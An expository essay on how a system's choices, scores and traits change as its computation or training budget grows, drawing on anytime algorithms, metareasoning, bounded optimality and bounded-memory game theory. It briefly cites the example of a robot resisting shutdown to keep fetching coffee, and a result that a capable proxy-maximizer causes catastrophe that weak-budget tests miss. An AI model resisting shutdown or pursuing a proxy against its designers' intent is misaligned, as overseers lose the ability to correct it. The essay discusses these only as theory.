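# How behavior under a fixed goal changes as the optimization budget grows

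## What the question means: goal, budget and ideal

Computer scientists and decision theorists often describe a system by the score it works to maximize. A chess program searches for winning moves, and developers train language models toward answers that receive a high reward. A system's behavior depends on both this score and its optimization budget, which might be measured in seconds on the clock, positions examined, or weeks of training. If the score stays fixed and the budget grows, does the behavior settle down, or does it pass through stages unlike both the beginning and the end? Is there a budget beyond which the system behaves as it would with no limit?

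The *goal*, or objective, is a function that scores outcomes, and designers build or train the system to score high on it. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action in each situation. The *optimization budget* is whatever limits how hard the system pursues the goal. *Ideal pursuit* is what a system with the same goal and information would do if it had unlimited computation. The goal has to stay fixed as the budget changes because a new goal could itself change the behavior. If a chess program starts playing recklessly after its programmers begin rewarding quick wins, that doesn't show how thinking time affects its play.

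### Kinds of budget

Some budgets, such as running time and memory, limit what a system does once it faces a problem. A game program also has a search depth, which is the number of moves it looks ahead. A language model may have a set number of attempts, as in best-of-n, which draws n candidate answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Other budgets apply before the system faces the problem. The most important is the amount of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that makes rewarded behavior more likely.

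These two groups act on a system differently. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) plots the performance a system can reach against the work it is allowed to do. Extra computation on the problem at hand moves an unchanged system along its curve, while training can replace the curve. For instance, one neural network learned from the values that a chess engine's search had assigned to moves, and it plays strongly without searching during the game because the work happened earlier. So "more optimization" is ambiguous unless we say which budget grew, and more training may not change a system in the same way as more time.

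### Computation and information

Ideal pursuit has unlimited computation but limited knowledge. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximizes its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has acquired from its environment. Such an agent can lose a bet, but never because it failed to think the bet over. They add that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time.

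An example from Sunehag separates the two limits. A program accepts exactly one string of n binary digits, and a search procedure tries the candidates in order until the program accepts one. In the worst case the right string comes last, and the search takes 2ⁿ tests. A hint that gives the first digit halves this number, and each further digit halves it again. For n = 20, the search needs up to 1,048,576 tests with no hint, 1,024 with ten digits and one with all twenty. Yet an ideal agent learns nothing new from the hint, because the program already determines the answer. Chess endgames are similar. The rules determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost, but working out the full table still takes enormous computation.

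When a system bets on a fair coin, unlimited computation leaves its chance of winning at one half, but a glimpse of the coin raises it to one. If the system bets differently after the glimpse, its ideal has changed along with its behavior. Training often mixes the effects of computation and information, because each additional episode uses computation and also provides data. Anyone who claims that a trained system is approaching "the" ideal therefore has to specify what information that ideal is based on.

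The ideal can also be far out of reach. The best-known formal version, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Its definition ignores the computation this requires. Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for systems that eventually return the choice that was rational when they started deliberating. A chess program with this property will find the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A system can therefore provably reach the ideal in the limit but never come near it in practice.

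### Measuring optimization in bits

Budgets measured in seconds and in samples have no common unit, but we can instead measure the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The negative base-two logarithm of that fraction is the optimization power in bits. For example, the second-best outcome out of eight scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

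Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely beforehand, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, so the fraction becomes the default probability of doing at least this well. Here the default is the *base distribution*, which describes how the system behaves before anyone applies optimization to it.

A system with three actions, A, B and C, illustrates how the measure works. By default, it nearly always takes A, which is worth nothing. It occasionally takes B, and once in a thousand times it takes C, the best action.

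| Action | Base probability | Payoff | Base probability of doing at least this well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 | 9.97 |

The base distribution has an average payoff of 0.101. An ideal agent that knows the payoffs always takes C, for an average of 2.

The bits depend only on the order of the payoffs. If the payoff of C rises from 2 to 2,000, the last column doesn't change, even though missing C now means missing a payoff a thousand times as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring payoffs from the worst outcome upward. The fix fails because adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the measure arbitrarily low.

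Readers of the two essays raised a different objection that matters more here. One pointed out that the measure ignores the number of trials and the time taken. Another imagined two buttons side by side, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. In the three-action example, a system that happens to know which action is C scores 9.97 bits without any effort. These bits measure how far the result lies from the base distribution in the direction of the goal, not the resources used to reach it, so they cannot replace the budget.

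A related quantity, the *KL divergence*, measures how far a whole policy has moved. For an optimized distribution q and a base distribution p, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions or outcomes x. Base-two logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Take a coin that lands heads half the time, and bend it so that it lands heads three quarters of the time. The divergence is 0.75 log₂(1.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. A coin that always lands heads has moved by one full bit. The order of the two distributions matters: starting from the bent coin and straightening it gives about 0.21 bits.

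In the three-action example, a policy that always takes C has a KL divergence of log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits from the base. This matches the number in the table because when a system restricts itself to outcomes above some level and otherwise keeps their base proportions, its KL divergence equals Yudkowsky's bits for that level. But KL divergence does not depend on the goal. A policy that always takes A has a divergence of 0.15 bits, though its average payoff is zero, down from 0.101 under the base.

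### Scores, choices and traits

Behavior can converge in more than one sense as the budget grows. *Score convergence* means the value achieved on the goal approaches the best attainable value. *Choice convergence* means the action chosen stops changing. Behavior also has *traits*, which are measurable properties, such as flattery or caution, that need not appear in the goal.

Theorists sometimes define an optimizer partly by the convergence of its score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer by its optimizing power k. At k = 0, it leaves the base distribution unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the goal never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value available. These conditions don't restrict how the optimizer chooses among outcomes of equal value, so if two outcomes tie for first place, it can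 keep switching between them as k grows, however large k becomes.

Near-ties cause similar trouble at finite budgets. Suppose a program must choose between action X, worth 1, and action Y, worth 0.999. It has the exact value of Y but must estimate the value of X. After n steps of computation, its estimate is too low by 1/n if n is odd and too high by 1/n if n is even. The program picks whichever action looks better, so below 1,000 steps it picks Y at odd budgets and X at even ones, and from 1,000 steps onward it always picks X. Its choice flips 999 times as the budget grows from 1 to 1,000 steps, but its score never drops below 99.9% of the best attainable. If Y is worth exactly 1, the choice keeps flipping at every budget, and the score is always perfect.

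How much does a good score reveal about the choice, then? It depends on the gap. Let δ be the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, and let ε be the amount by which the system's expected score falls short of the best. Every departure from the best action costs at least δ, so

probability of not taking the best action ≤ ε/δ.

If the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions is 1, an average shortfall of 0.001 from the best score means that the system takes the best action at least 99.9% of the time. If the gap is only 0.001, the system could have the same shortfall without ever taking the best action. When a finite set of actions has a single best one, the system's choice must converge to it if the average score converges to the best score, but we can't tell from this how soon that will happen.

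An agent that finds the right action may also abandon it after more thought. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program that manages its thinking perfectly under a time limit. They remark that it would usually play the move that ideal pursuit selects, but in a sense by accident, because further deliberation might lead it to choose a different move.

Something like this happens in real training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied RL agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each joystick action and preferring the highest. Late in training on Pong, when performance had stopped changing and was arguably optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Near-ties between action values explain part of this, since a method that widens the gaps substantially reduced the switching. But they probably don't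 explain all of it, because most switches were not between equivalent actions. Switching also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear one, which suggests that noisy learning in deep networks is another cause.

Traits can change with the budget even when nothing in the goal suggests they will. Russell and Subramanian recount a game theory result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the players have no limits and play a fixed number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. If each player's memory has fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so it is the memory limit that makes cooperation possible.

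A trait can also rise before it falls. Cross and colleagues illustrate their definition with four outcomes of increasing value. At power 1 the best two have gained probability over the base, but by power 10 only the best one is still gaining. In the three-action example, if B is the only action that involves flattering someone, flattery occurs 9.9% of the time in the base distribution and never under ideal pursuit. How often it occurs in between depends on the kind of budget and how the system uses it, so it can't be determined from those two figures alone.

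### Switch points and clean thresholds

A *switch point* is a budget at which the preferred or most likely action changes. A *clean threshold* is a single budget beyond which choices match the ideal in every problem of a given class. The program that chooses between X and Y has 999 switch points, and beyond the last of them its choice is always right. But if the gap shrinks to a millionth, the choice keeps flipping up to a million steps. A class that contains every positive gap therefore has no clean threshold, because any proposed budget fails on some problem with a smaller gap. A finite class has one if the choice settles on the ideal in each of its problems. That threshold is the largest of the problems' last switch points.

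Under mild conditions, Sunehag proves that for a given system and any computable, ever-growing list of work limits, there is a fixed scoring rule whose successive levels the system cannot reach within the corresponding limits, so no single budget is enough for every level. The proof tailors the rule to defeat that particular system, which makes it weak evidence about ordinary tasks, but it does rule out a clean threshold as a general law.

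### Reasoning across budgets

These distinctions matter in agent foundations, the field that studies goal-directed systems through idealized models. Researchers in the field often draw conclusions about real machines from what an ideal agent would do. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, says that to call a system goal-directed is to predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve its goal. The standard example is a robot that resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically, one by searching for the best move and the other by reading its moves from a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the other loses to almost anyone. So matching the ideal on familiar problems is poor evidence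 that a system will match it on new ones.

Even a sound theorem about ideal agents may not hold for agents that fall short of the ideal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) studies which situations leave an optimal agent best placed to achieve a wide range of goals. An appendix replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. In one example, the theory for optimal agents favors one of two states, but the other in a sense gives more power to an agent that has only begun to explore, so the ranking depends on how much the agent has worked out.

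Developers face the same problem in reverse when they test a weak system to predict how a strong one will behave. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows how badly such predictions can fail when the goal is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers intended. An agent with tightly constrained capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs by the designers' own standards. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. Tests of only the constrained agent would give good results, and more tests at the same budget would not reveal the budget at which the behavior becomes harmful.

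## One program given more time: anytime algorithms

The simplest way to raise an optimization budget is to let a program run for longer while keeping the code, the problem and the goal the same. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has plenty of time for some and hardly any for others. A program that needs eight seconds to produce an answer is useless when the object will be gone in five. Dean and Boddy wanted programs that return some answer whenever they are stopped, and better answers the longer they run, which they named *anytime algorithms*.

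Anytime algorithms suit problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the resources (Zilberstein, 1996, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*). Many familiar methods are anytime algorithms, including chess programs that look one move further ahead each time they finish a search.

### Performance profiles

A *performance profile* gives the quality of a program's answer as a function of its running time. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. A one-shot profile stays at zero until the program finishes and then jumps to its full value. Others rise in a straight line, sometimes until they reach a ceiling. Programmers usually hope for a profile that is *monotone*, meaning that quality never falls, and that has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each second adds no more quality than the one before.

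Diminishing returns make it easy to divide time between tasks. Suppose the robot has three seconds to spend on two objects, A and B. Successive seconds add 5, 3 and 1 to the expected payoff if spent on A, and 4, 2 and 1 if spent on B. If the robot always works on the object with the larger immediate gain, it collects 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, the most it can get. But if A instead yields nothing for two seconds and 20 in the third, a robot following the same rule never works on A and collects 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 rather than 20.

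A profile usually describes an average or a guarantee, so the answer in a single run may not improve at every step. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with the interval from 1 to 2, guess the midpoint, and keep whichever half contains the root. Each step halves the largest possible error, but the actual error can still grow. The first guess, 1.5, is off by 0.086, and the second, 1.25, is off by 0.164. The program can fix this by keeping its best guess so far, because it can check each guess by squaring it and comparing the result with 2. A robot can't do this when classifying an object if it can't tell whether its classification is correct.

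Language models that reason at length before answering are close to being anytime algorithms. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, recorded models' full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and made the models answer. Accuracy mostly rose with later cuts, though one model, Magistral, sometimes did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish. After an early cut on a hard problem, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. A plot of accuracy against the length of reasoning before the cut therefore understates the computation used for early answers.

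### Programs that need to know their deadline

A *contract algorithm* can use any amount of time but has to be given the amount in advance. With an hour to plan a route, it might spend 50 minutes collecting possible roads and ten joining them up, so if someone stops it after half an hour, it may have no route to return. An *interruptible algorithm* can return an answer whenever it is stopped, even without warning.

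In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Russell and Zilberstein found a way to build an interruptible algorithm from a contract algorithm. The new algorithm runs the contract algorithm with a limit of one second, then restarts it with limits of two seconds, four, eight, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest completed run.

The cost is at most a factor of four in time. The runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, say at 30.9 seconds. The 16-second run is then incomplete and the longest finished run lasted 8 seconds, whereas a program that knew the deadline could have used all 30.9. The ratio is about 3.9. In general, just before the run of length 2ⁱ⁺¹ finishes, the elapsed time is almost 2ⁱ⁺² − 1 and the longest finished run has length 2ⁱ, so the ratio stays below four but comes as close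 to it as we like. (This assumes that no interruption comes before the first run ends.)

Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is b times as long as the last, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for either tripling or growing by 50%. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) confirms that no schedule has a ratio below 4 and that only doubling schedules achieve 4.

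Cutting a program's time by a factor of four can reduce quality by very different amounts, depending on its performance profile. If quality after t seconds is 1 − 1/t, cutting the time from 32 seconds to 8 lowers quality from 0.97 to 0.88. The same cut lowers quality to zero if the profile is one-shot and the program needs 20 seconds, because the program stops before it has produced a result.

Knowing the deadline helps, but a small error in the forecast can erase most of the benefit. With a correct forecast, we can scale a doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the deadline. This lowers the ratio from four to two, the same gain as using a machine twice as fast. If the interruption comes slightly early, that run is unfinished and the ratio returns to nearly four. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule that achieves both the ratio of two and the worst-case guarantee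 of four has this weakness.

Telling a program about a deadline can also change how it behaves. Wu and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and told them to hurry, but left them free to continue. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, a failure the researchers call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A profile measured by stopping a program without warning may therefore not predict how it will behave when told to hurry.

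### When more thought is worth its cost

So far the deadline has come from outside. A program that pays for its own time has to decide when to stop. Russell and Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), based this decision on the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the decision, minus the cost of the computation. For a single computation followed by a choice,

value = E[ max over a of U(a | result) ] − max over a of U(a) − cost,

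where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a on present beliefs, U(a | result) is its expected payoff once the result is known, and E averages over the possible results. If no computation has positive value, the program should stop and act.

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 6 or 12 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so a program that has to choose now takes A and gets 10. If it first works out the value of B, half the time it finds 12 and takes B, and half the time it finds 6 and takes A. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. Working out B's value raises the expected payoff by 1, so it is worth doing only if the time it takes is worth less than 1.

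Computation has value here only because it can change the choice. If B were worth either 6 or 9.9, the program would take A whatever it found, so even a very small amount of computation would be wasted. The size of a possible loss can also be irrelevant. If B's bad outcome were −100 instead of 6, the computation would still add exactly 1, because the program would take A in that case anyway.

Computations can also be worthless alone but valuable together. Let A again be worth 10, and let B be worth 12 if it passes two independent tests and 6 otherwise, with an even chance of passing each test. Even if B passes the first test, its expected value is only 9, so one test can't change the program's choice. With both tests, the program finds that B is worth 12 a quarter of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 10.5. If each test subtracts 0.1 from the payoff and the program runs the second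 only when B passes the first, the average deduction is 0.15, which leaves 10.35. A program that evaluates one test at a time would miss this gain because it would never run the first test. The full definition, set out in *Learning to select computations* (2017), avoids this mistake by assuming that the program continues optimally after the first computation. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the optimal sequence of computations is intractable, so real programs have to approximate.

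Leaving out costs, the profile in this example is 10 with no tests, 10 with one and 10.5 with two. Someone who watched the program only with budgets of zero and one might conclude that extra time makes no difference.

### Deciding from a few samples

Diminishing returns can be steep enough that very little thought is best. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from a puzzle. When researchers tell people that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and ask how long it will bake in total, the answers taken together match what an ideal statistician would expect, but individual answers vary as if each person had imagined only one or a few cakes.

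In their model, an agent chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The agent believes the first is correct with probability p. An ideal agent picks the more likely option. A sampling agent imagines k outcomes, drawn according to its beliefs, and picks the option that is correct in most of them. The imagined outcomes add no information about the world, so k is purely a computational budget.

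If every value of p is equally likely, the model gives these averages:

| Samples | Correct decisions | Agreement with the ideal agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | 100% |

The first sample closes two thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing and the ideal agent. After k samples, for odd k, the remaining shortfall is 1/(4(k + 2)). Agreement with the ideal agent's choice improves more slowly. With 101 samples, the agent's accuracy is about a quarter of a percentage point below the ideal, but it still picks the other option in about 4% of decisions. In most of these cases p is close to one half, so the disagreement has little effect on accuracy.

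Sampling also takes time that the agent could spend on further decisions. Suppose it has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice earns a dollar. Random guessing earns $50 on average. If the agent draws one sample per decision, at one second each, it makes 50 decisions and earns about $33. When wrong answers cost as much as right ones earn, Vul and colleagues find that a single sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. One sample remains best over a wide range of sampling times even with 32 options, although the best number reached 75 when sampling took very little time.

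People seem to adjust their effort in the direction this model predicts. Across 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes, the effective number of samples rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61). This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers inferred the number of samples from people's choices and the studies differed in many ways besides the stakes.

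### Anchoring as unfinished computation

A sampling agent may be unable to draw even one sample directly from its beliefs, and may have to work toward one from a starting point. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman used this idea in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012) to explain *anchoring*, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. For example, when people are asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, they tend to start from Earth's 365 days and adjust upward, but not far enough.

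In the model, the mind proposes a random change to its current estimate at each step. It always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. Over many steps, the influence of the starting point disappears, and the average remaining bias shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

The true figure for Mars is 687 days, so an estimate that starts at 365 is off by 322. Suppose each step removes a fifth of the gap on average, and the time it takes is as bad as ten days of error. Another step is worthwhile until the gap drops below 50 days, which takes nine steps and leaves an average estimate of about 644. For a busier person, whose time matters twice as much, it is best to stop after six steps, at about 603. That answer is closer to 365, even though the goal and the knowledge are the same. Lieder and colleagues found that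 ten steps or fewer were best across a wide range of values for time, whereas statisticians often run the same algorithm for thousands of steps.

They compared the model with an earlier experiment in which 54 people estimated six quantities, including the Martian year and the freezing point of vodka. The predicted and observed adjustments correlated at 0.95. The fit is close but rests on six data points, and the researchers estimated the cost per step from the same answers. In another experiment, some participants had to remember eight letters while estimating. Their answers implied a cost per step of 0.31, compared with 0.18 for people with nothing to remember. Two later experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) provide a better test because they varied the costs of time and error directly. People made smaller adjustments when the cost of time was high and larger ones when the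 cost of error was high.

### Smooth scores and abrupt choices

A steadily improving estimate can produce a sudden change in a decision based on it. Suppose the question is whether the Martian year is longer than 600 days. In the example above, the average estimate is 581 days after five steps and 603 after six, so the answer switches from no to yes at the sixth step, though nothing unusual happens to the estimate there. Lieder and colleagues similarly point out that bias hardly affects the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions unless it pushes the estimated probability across 50%.

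Averaging can hide jumps as well. If 100 problems have one-shot profiles, with the first solved after one second, the second after two, and so on up to 100, the average profile is a nearly straight line, even though each answer improves in a single jump.

A good profile limits the average loss from the remaining wrong choices. If the gap between the best action and the runner-up is known, it also limits how common those choices are. But it doesn't show which choices are wrong or whether they share a trait that matters.

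This can happen when disasters are rare. Vul and colleagues assume that a decision is simply right or wrong, which favors small samples. Suppose instead that a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 10,000 otherwise, while declining it pays nothing. The gamble is worth about −9 on average, so an ideal agent declines. An agent that averages k imagined outcomes accepts unless at least one of them is a disaster (for k up to 10,000). It therefore accepts with probability 0.999ᵏ, which is 99% with ten samples, 50% with 693, and less than 1% with 5,000. As k grows, the agent goes from nearly always gambling to nearly always declining, while its expected payoff rises smoothly with diminishing returns throughout.

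## The best program for a limited machine

So far the program has stayed the same while its running time grew. But a designer with a faster machine can also write a new program, and the best program for a large budget may be completely different from the best one for a small budget.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

Economists traditionally assumed that people and firms pick the best available option, as if comparing options took no time or effort. Herbert Simon objected that real decision makers have limited time and a limited ability to deliberate. In the 1940s and 1950s, he proposed basing economics on *bounded rationality* instead (Gottwald and Braun, 2018, *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*).

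Simon's best-known idea is *satisficing*, which means searching through the options until one meets a preset aspiration level, then taking it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveler who wants a hotel room for at most $150. Rooms at $149 and $1 are equally acceptable to this traveler, and a rewards program matters only if it was one of the requirements.

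The best aspiration level depends on the budget. Suppose the quality of each hotel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each look at another hotel reduces the traveler's payoff by c. If the best hotel so far has quality a, another look improves on it by (1 − a)²/2 on average, so the traveler should keep looking until this falls to c. When c is 0.02, the traveler should take the first hotel with quality above 0.8, which requires five looks on average. When c is 0.005, the level rises to 0.9 and the average search to ten looks. As c approaches 0, the level approaches 1 and satisficing becomes maximizing.

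In this example, the budget changes one number but not the procedure. Russell and Subramanian criticize work on satisficing for this limitation. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they didn't let the agent's structure vary.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard called *Type II rationality*, which means maximizing expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating. A chess program that manages its thinking perfectly under a time limit meets this standard. But deciding which positions to examine is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

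### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action immediately, and a calculatively rational agent takes it eventually. An agent with *metalevel rationality*, which is how they interpret Good's standard, carries out the best sequence of computations and then acts, but this notion ignores the time needed to find that sequence. An agent with *bounded optimality*, their own proposal, runs the best program that its machine can run. Designers control programs, and a program's running time includes any time spent choosing which computations to do.

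In symbols, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that run on M,

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments it may face, with a probability for each, and V is the average score of everything that happens when M runs l.

An old personal computer with eight megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of program memory, playing chess under tournament rules, could run any one of 2 raised to the power 2²⁶ possible programs. Most of them can't play legal chess. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest expected score, though nobody knows which. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but it certainly isn't the best program because it would lose on time.

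If a larger machine can do everything a smaller one can, its best score is at least as high, because the designer could always keep the smaller machine's program. But the best program can change completely from one machine to the next.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the address on each letter and has to send it to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition procedures, some faster and some more accurate. If the next letter's arrival time is known in advance, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If each second of running time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting this time penalty. But if the next letter may arrive at any moment, it can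 be better to run several procedures in turn and use the best answer available when it does.

Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if it has no answer by then. Either procedure alone scores 0.54. A program that runs the quick one and then the slow one has only the quick answer if the letter arrives between the first and fifth seconds, and has the slow answer after that. It scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. The scores change with the speed of the machine:

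| Machine speed | Quick only | Slow only | Quick, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Double | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.795 |
| Ten times | 0.594 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At half speed, the slow procedure adds nothing to the quick one. At every finite speed above that, the best program makes a rough guess and then improves on it. As the machine gets faster, the guess matters less and the best program's score approaches the ideal score. The guess becomes useless only when speed is unlimited, and the simplest ideal program omits it.

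In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 neural networks to choose from, with an assumed curve relating each network's running time to its accuracy. The sorter did best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware, and the gap grew when letters arrived less predictably.

In this example the designer finds the best sequence in advance, using none of the machine's resources. The designer can also learn the procedures from experience. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its quality is off by at most η, the program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2η. This guarantees score convergence as the errors shrink, but not choice convergence.

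### A faster machine in place of a better program

Finding the exact best program is usually too much to ask. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which lets a program make up for its flaws with a faster machine. A program l meets this standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

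Here kM is the same machine made k times as fast, n measures the complexity of the environment, and V* is the lowest score in any environment of that complexity. (Another version gives the machine k times as much memory.) The same k must work against every rival program at every complexity beyond n₀. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they judge ordinary algorithms.

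The doubling schedule for unknown deadlines gives one program that meets this standard for a whole family of deadlines. For the mail sorter, the best programs for deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds are quick, quick, slow and slow. If a machine four times as fast runs these in order, it has the quick answer after 0.25 seconds and the slow one after 1.5 seconds. No program on the original machine can produce them before one and four seconds, respectively. The schedule on the faster machine therefore does at least as well as any program on the original machine, whenever letters arrive. If delay makes an answer less valuable, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an aspiration level, as Simon might have done.

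The constant k concerns only scores, and a program that matches its rivals' scores on a faster machine may still make different mistakes. Russell and Subramanian speculate that on very small machines, a little extra speed or memory can change the best design significantly, while very powerful machines can simply carry out the ideal calculation. In between, they suggest, asymptotically optimal designs should stay stable over a wide range of machines. If they are right, changes in kind should be concentrated near the two ends of the range, but they neither prove nor test this.

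They also doubt the usual way of building limited systems, which is to write a program that would eventually find the ideal choice, then speed it up and approximate it. They believe, but say they haven't proved, that such programs may be poor starting points. The half-speed mail sorter shows how this could happen. A designer with unlimited speed would choose the slow procedure, but here it scores 0.18. Making it 10% faster raises the score to about 0.25, still well below the quick procedure's 0.48. On the other hand, chess programs that cut the ideal search short and estimate the rest play very well. How well an approximation of the ideal performs probably depends on whether an unfinished version of the calculation is useful.

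### People as limited machines

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain human thought. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths set out the method. A researcher describes the problem a person faces, proposes a set of algorithms the mind could use and the resources each would need, and works out which one best balances accuracy against resource use. The researcher then compares that algorithm's predictions with what people do and, if they don't match, revises the assumptions. An apparent bias may turn out to be a good use of limited resources, as in the model of anchoring.

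Critics object that with so much freedom to revise, the method can fit almost any behavior. In the example of the Martian year, stopping after three steps is optimal if the penalty for each step equals that for an error of 33 to 41 days, and stopping after twelve is optimal if it equals that for an error of 4.4 to 5.5 days. More generally, any behavior is optimal if the penalty for every alternative is large enough.

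A researcher can answer this by measuring the costs separately, or by changing them and predicting what will happen. The later anchoring experiments changed the costs, and the results matched the prediction, though they could have contradicted it. This is good evidence that people respond to these costs, but much weaker evidence that they respond optimally.

### Players with too little memory to betray

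Giving both players in a game more memory can leave them both worse off, as happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Defecting in the last round is safe because the other player cannot retaliate later. Since both will defect in round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium of this game, unlimited players defect throughout and earn 100 each, although they would have earned 300 each by cooperating in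 every round.

Now let each player be a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. The strategy tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states. Against tit-for-tat, a player can earn more than 300 only by cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round, which earns 301. This requires counting to 100, which takes 100 states. If both players have between 2 and 99 states, neither can do this, so tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

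Cooperation can survive with much more memory than this. Neyman proved the first general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis sharpened it in 1994. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their bounds for a game of n rounds:

| Number of states | Result |
|---|---|
| Both players between n^(1/k) and n^k | For large n, some equilibrium pays each player more than 3 − 1/k per round |
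| At least one player below 2^(cn), where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) | For large n, some equilibrium pays each player more than 3 − ε per round |
| Both players at least 2^(n−1) | The only equilibrium is to defect in every round |

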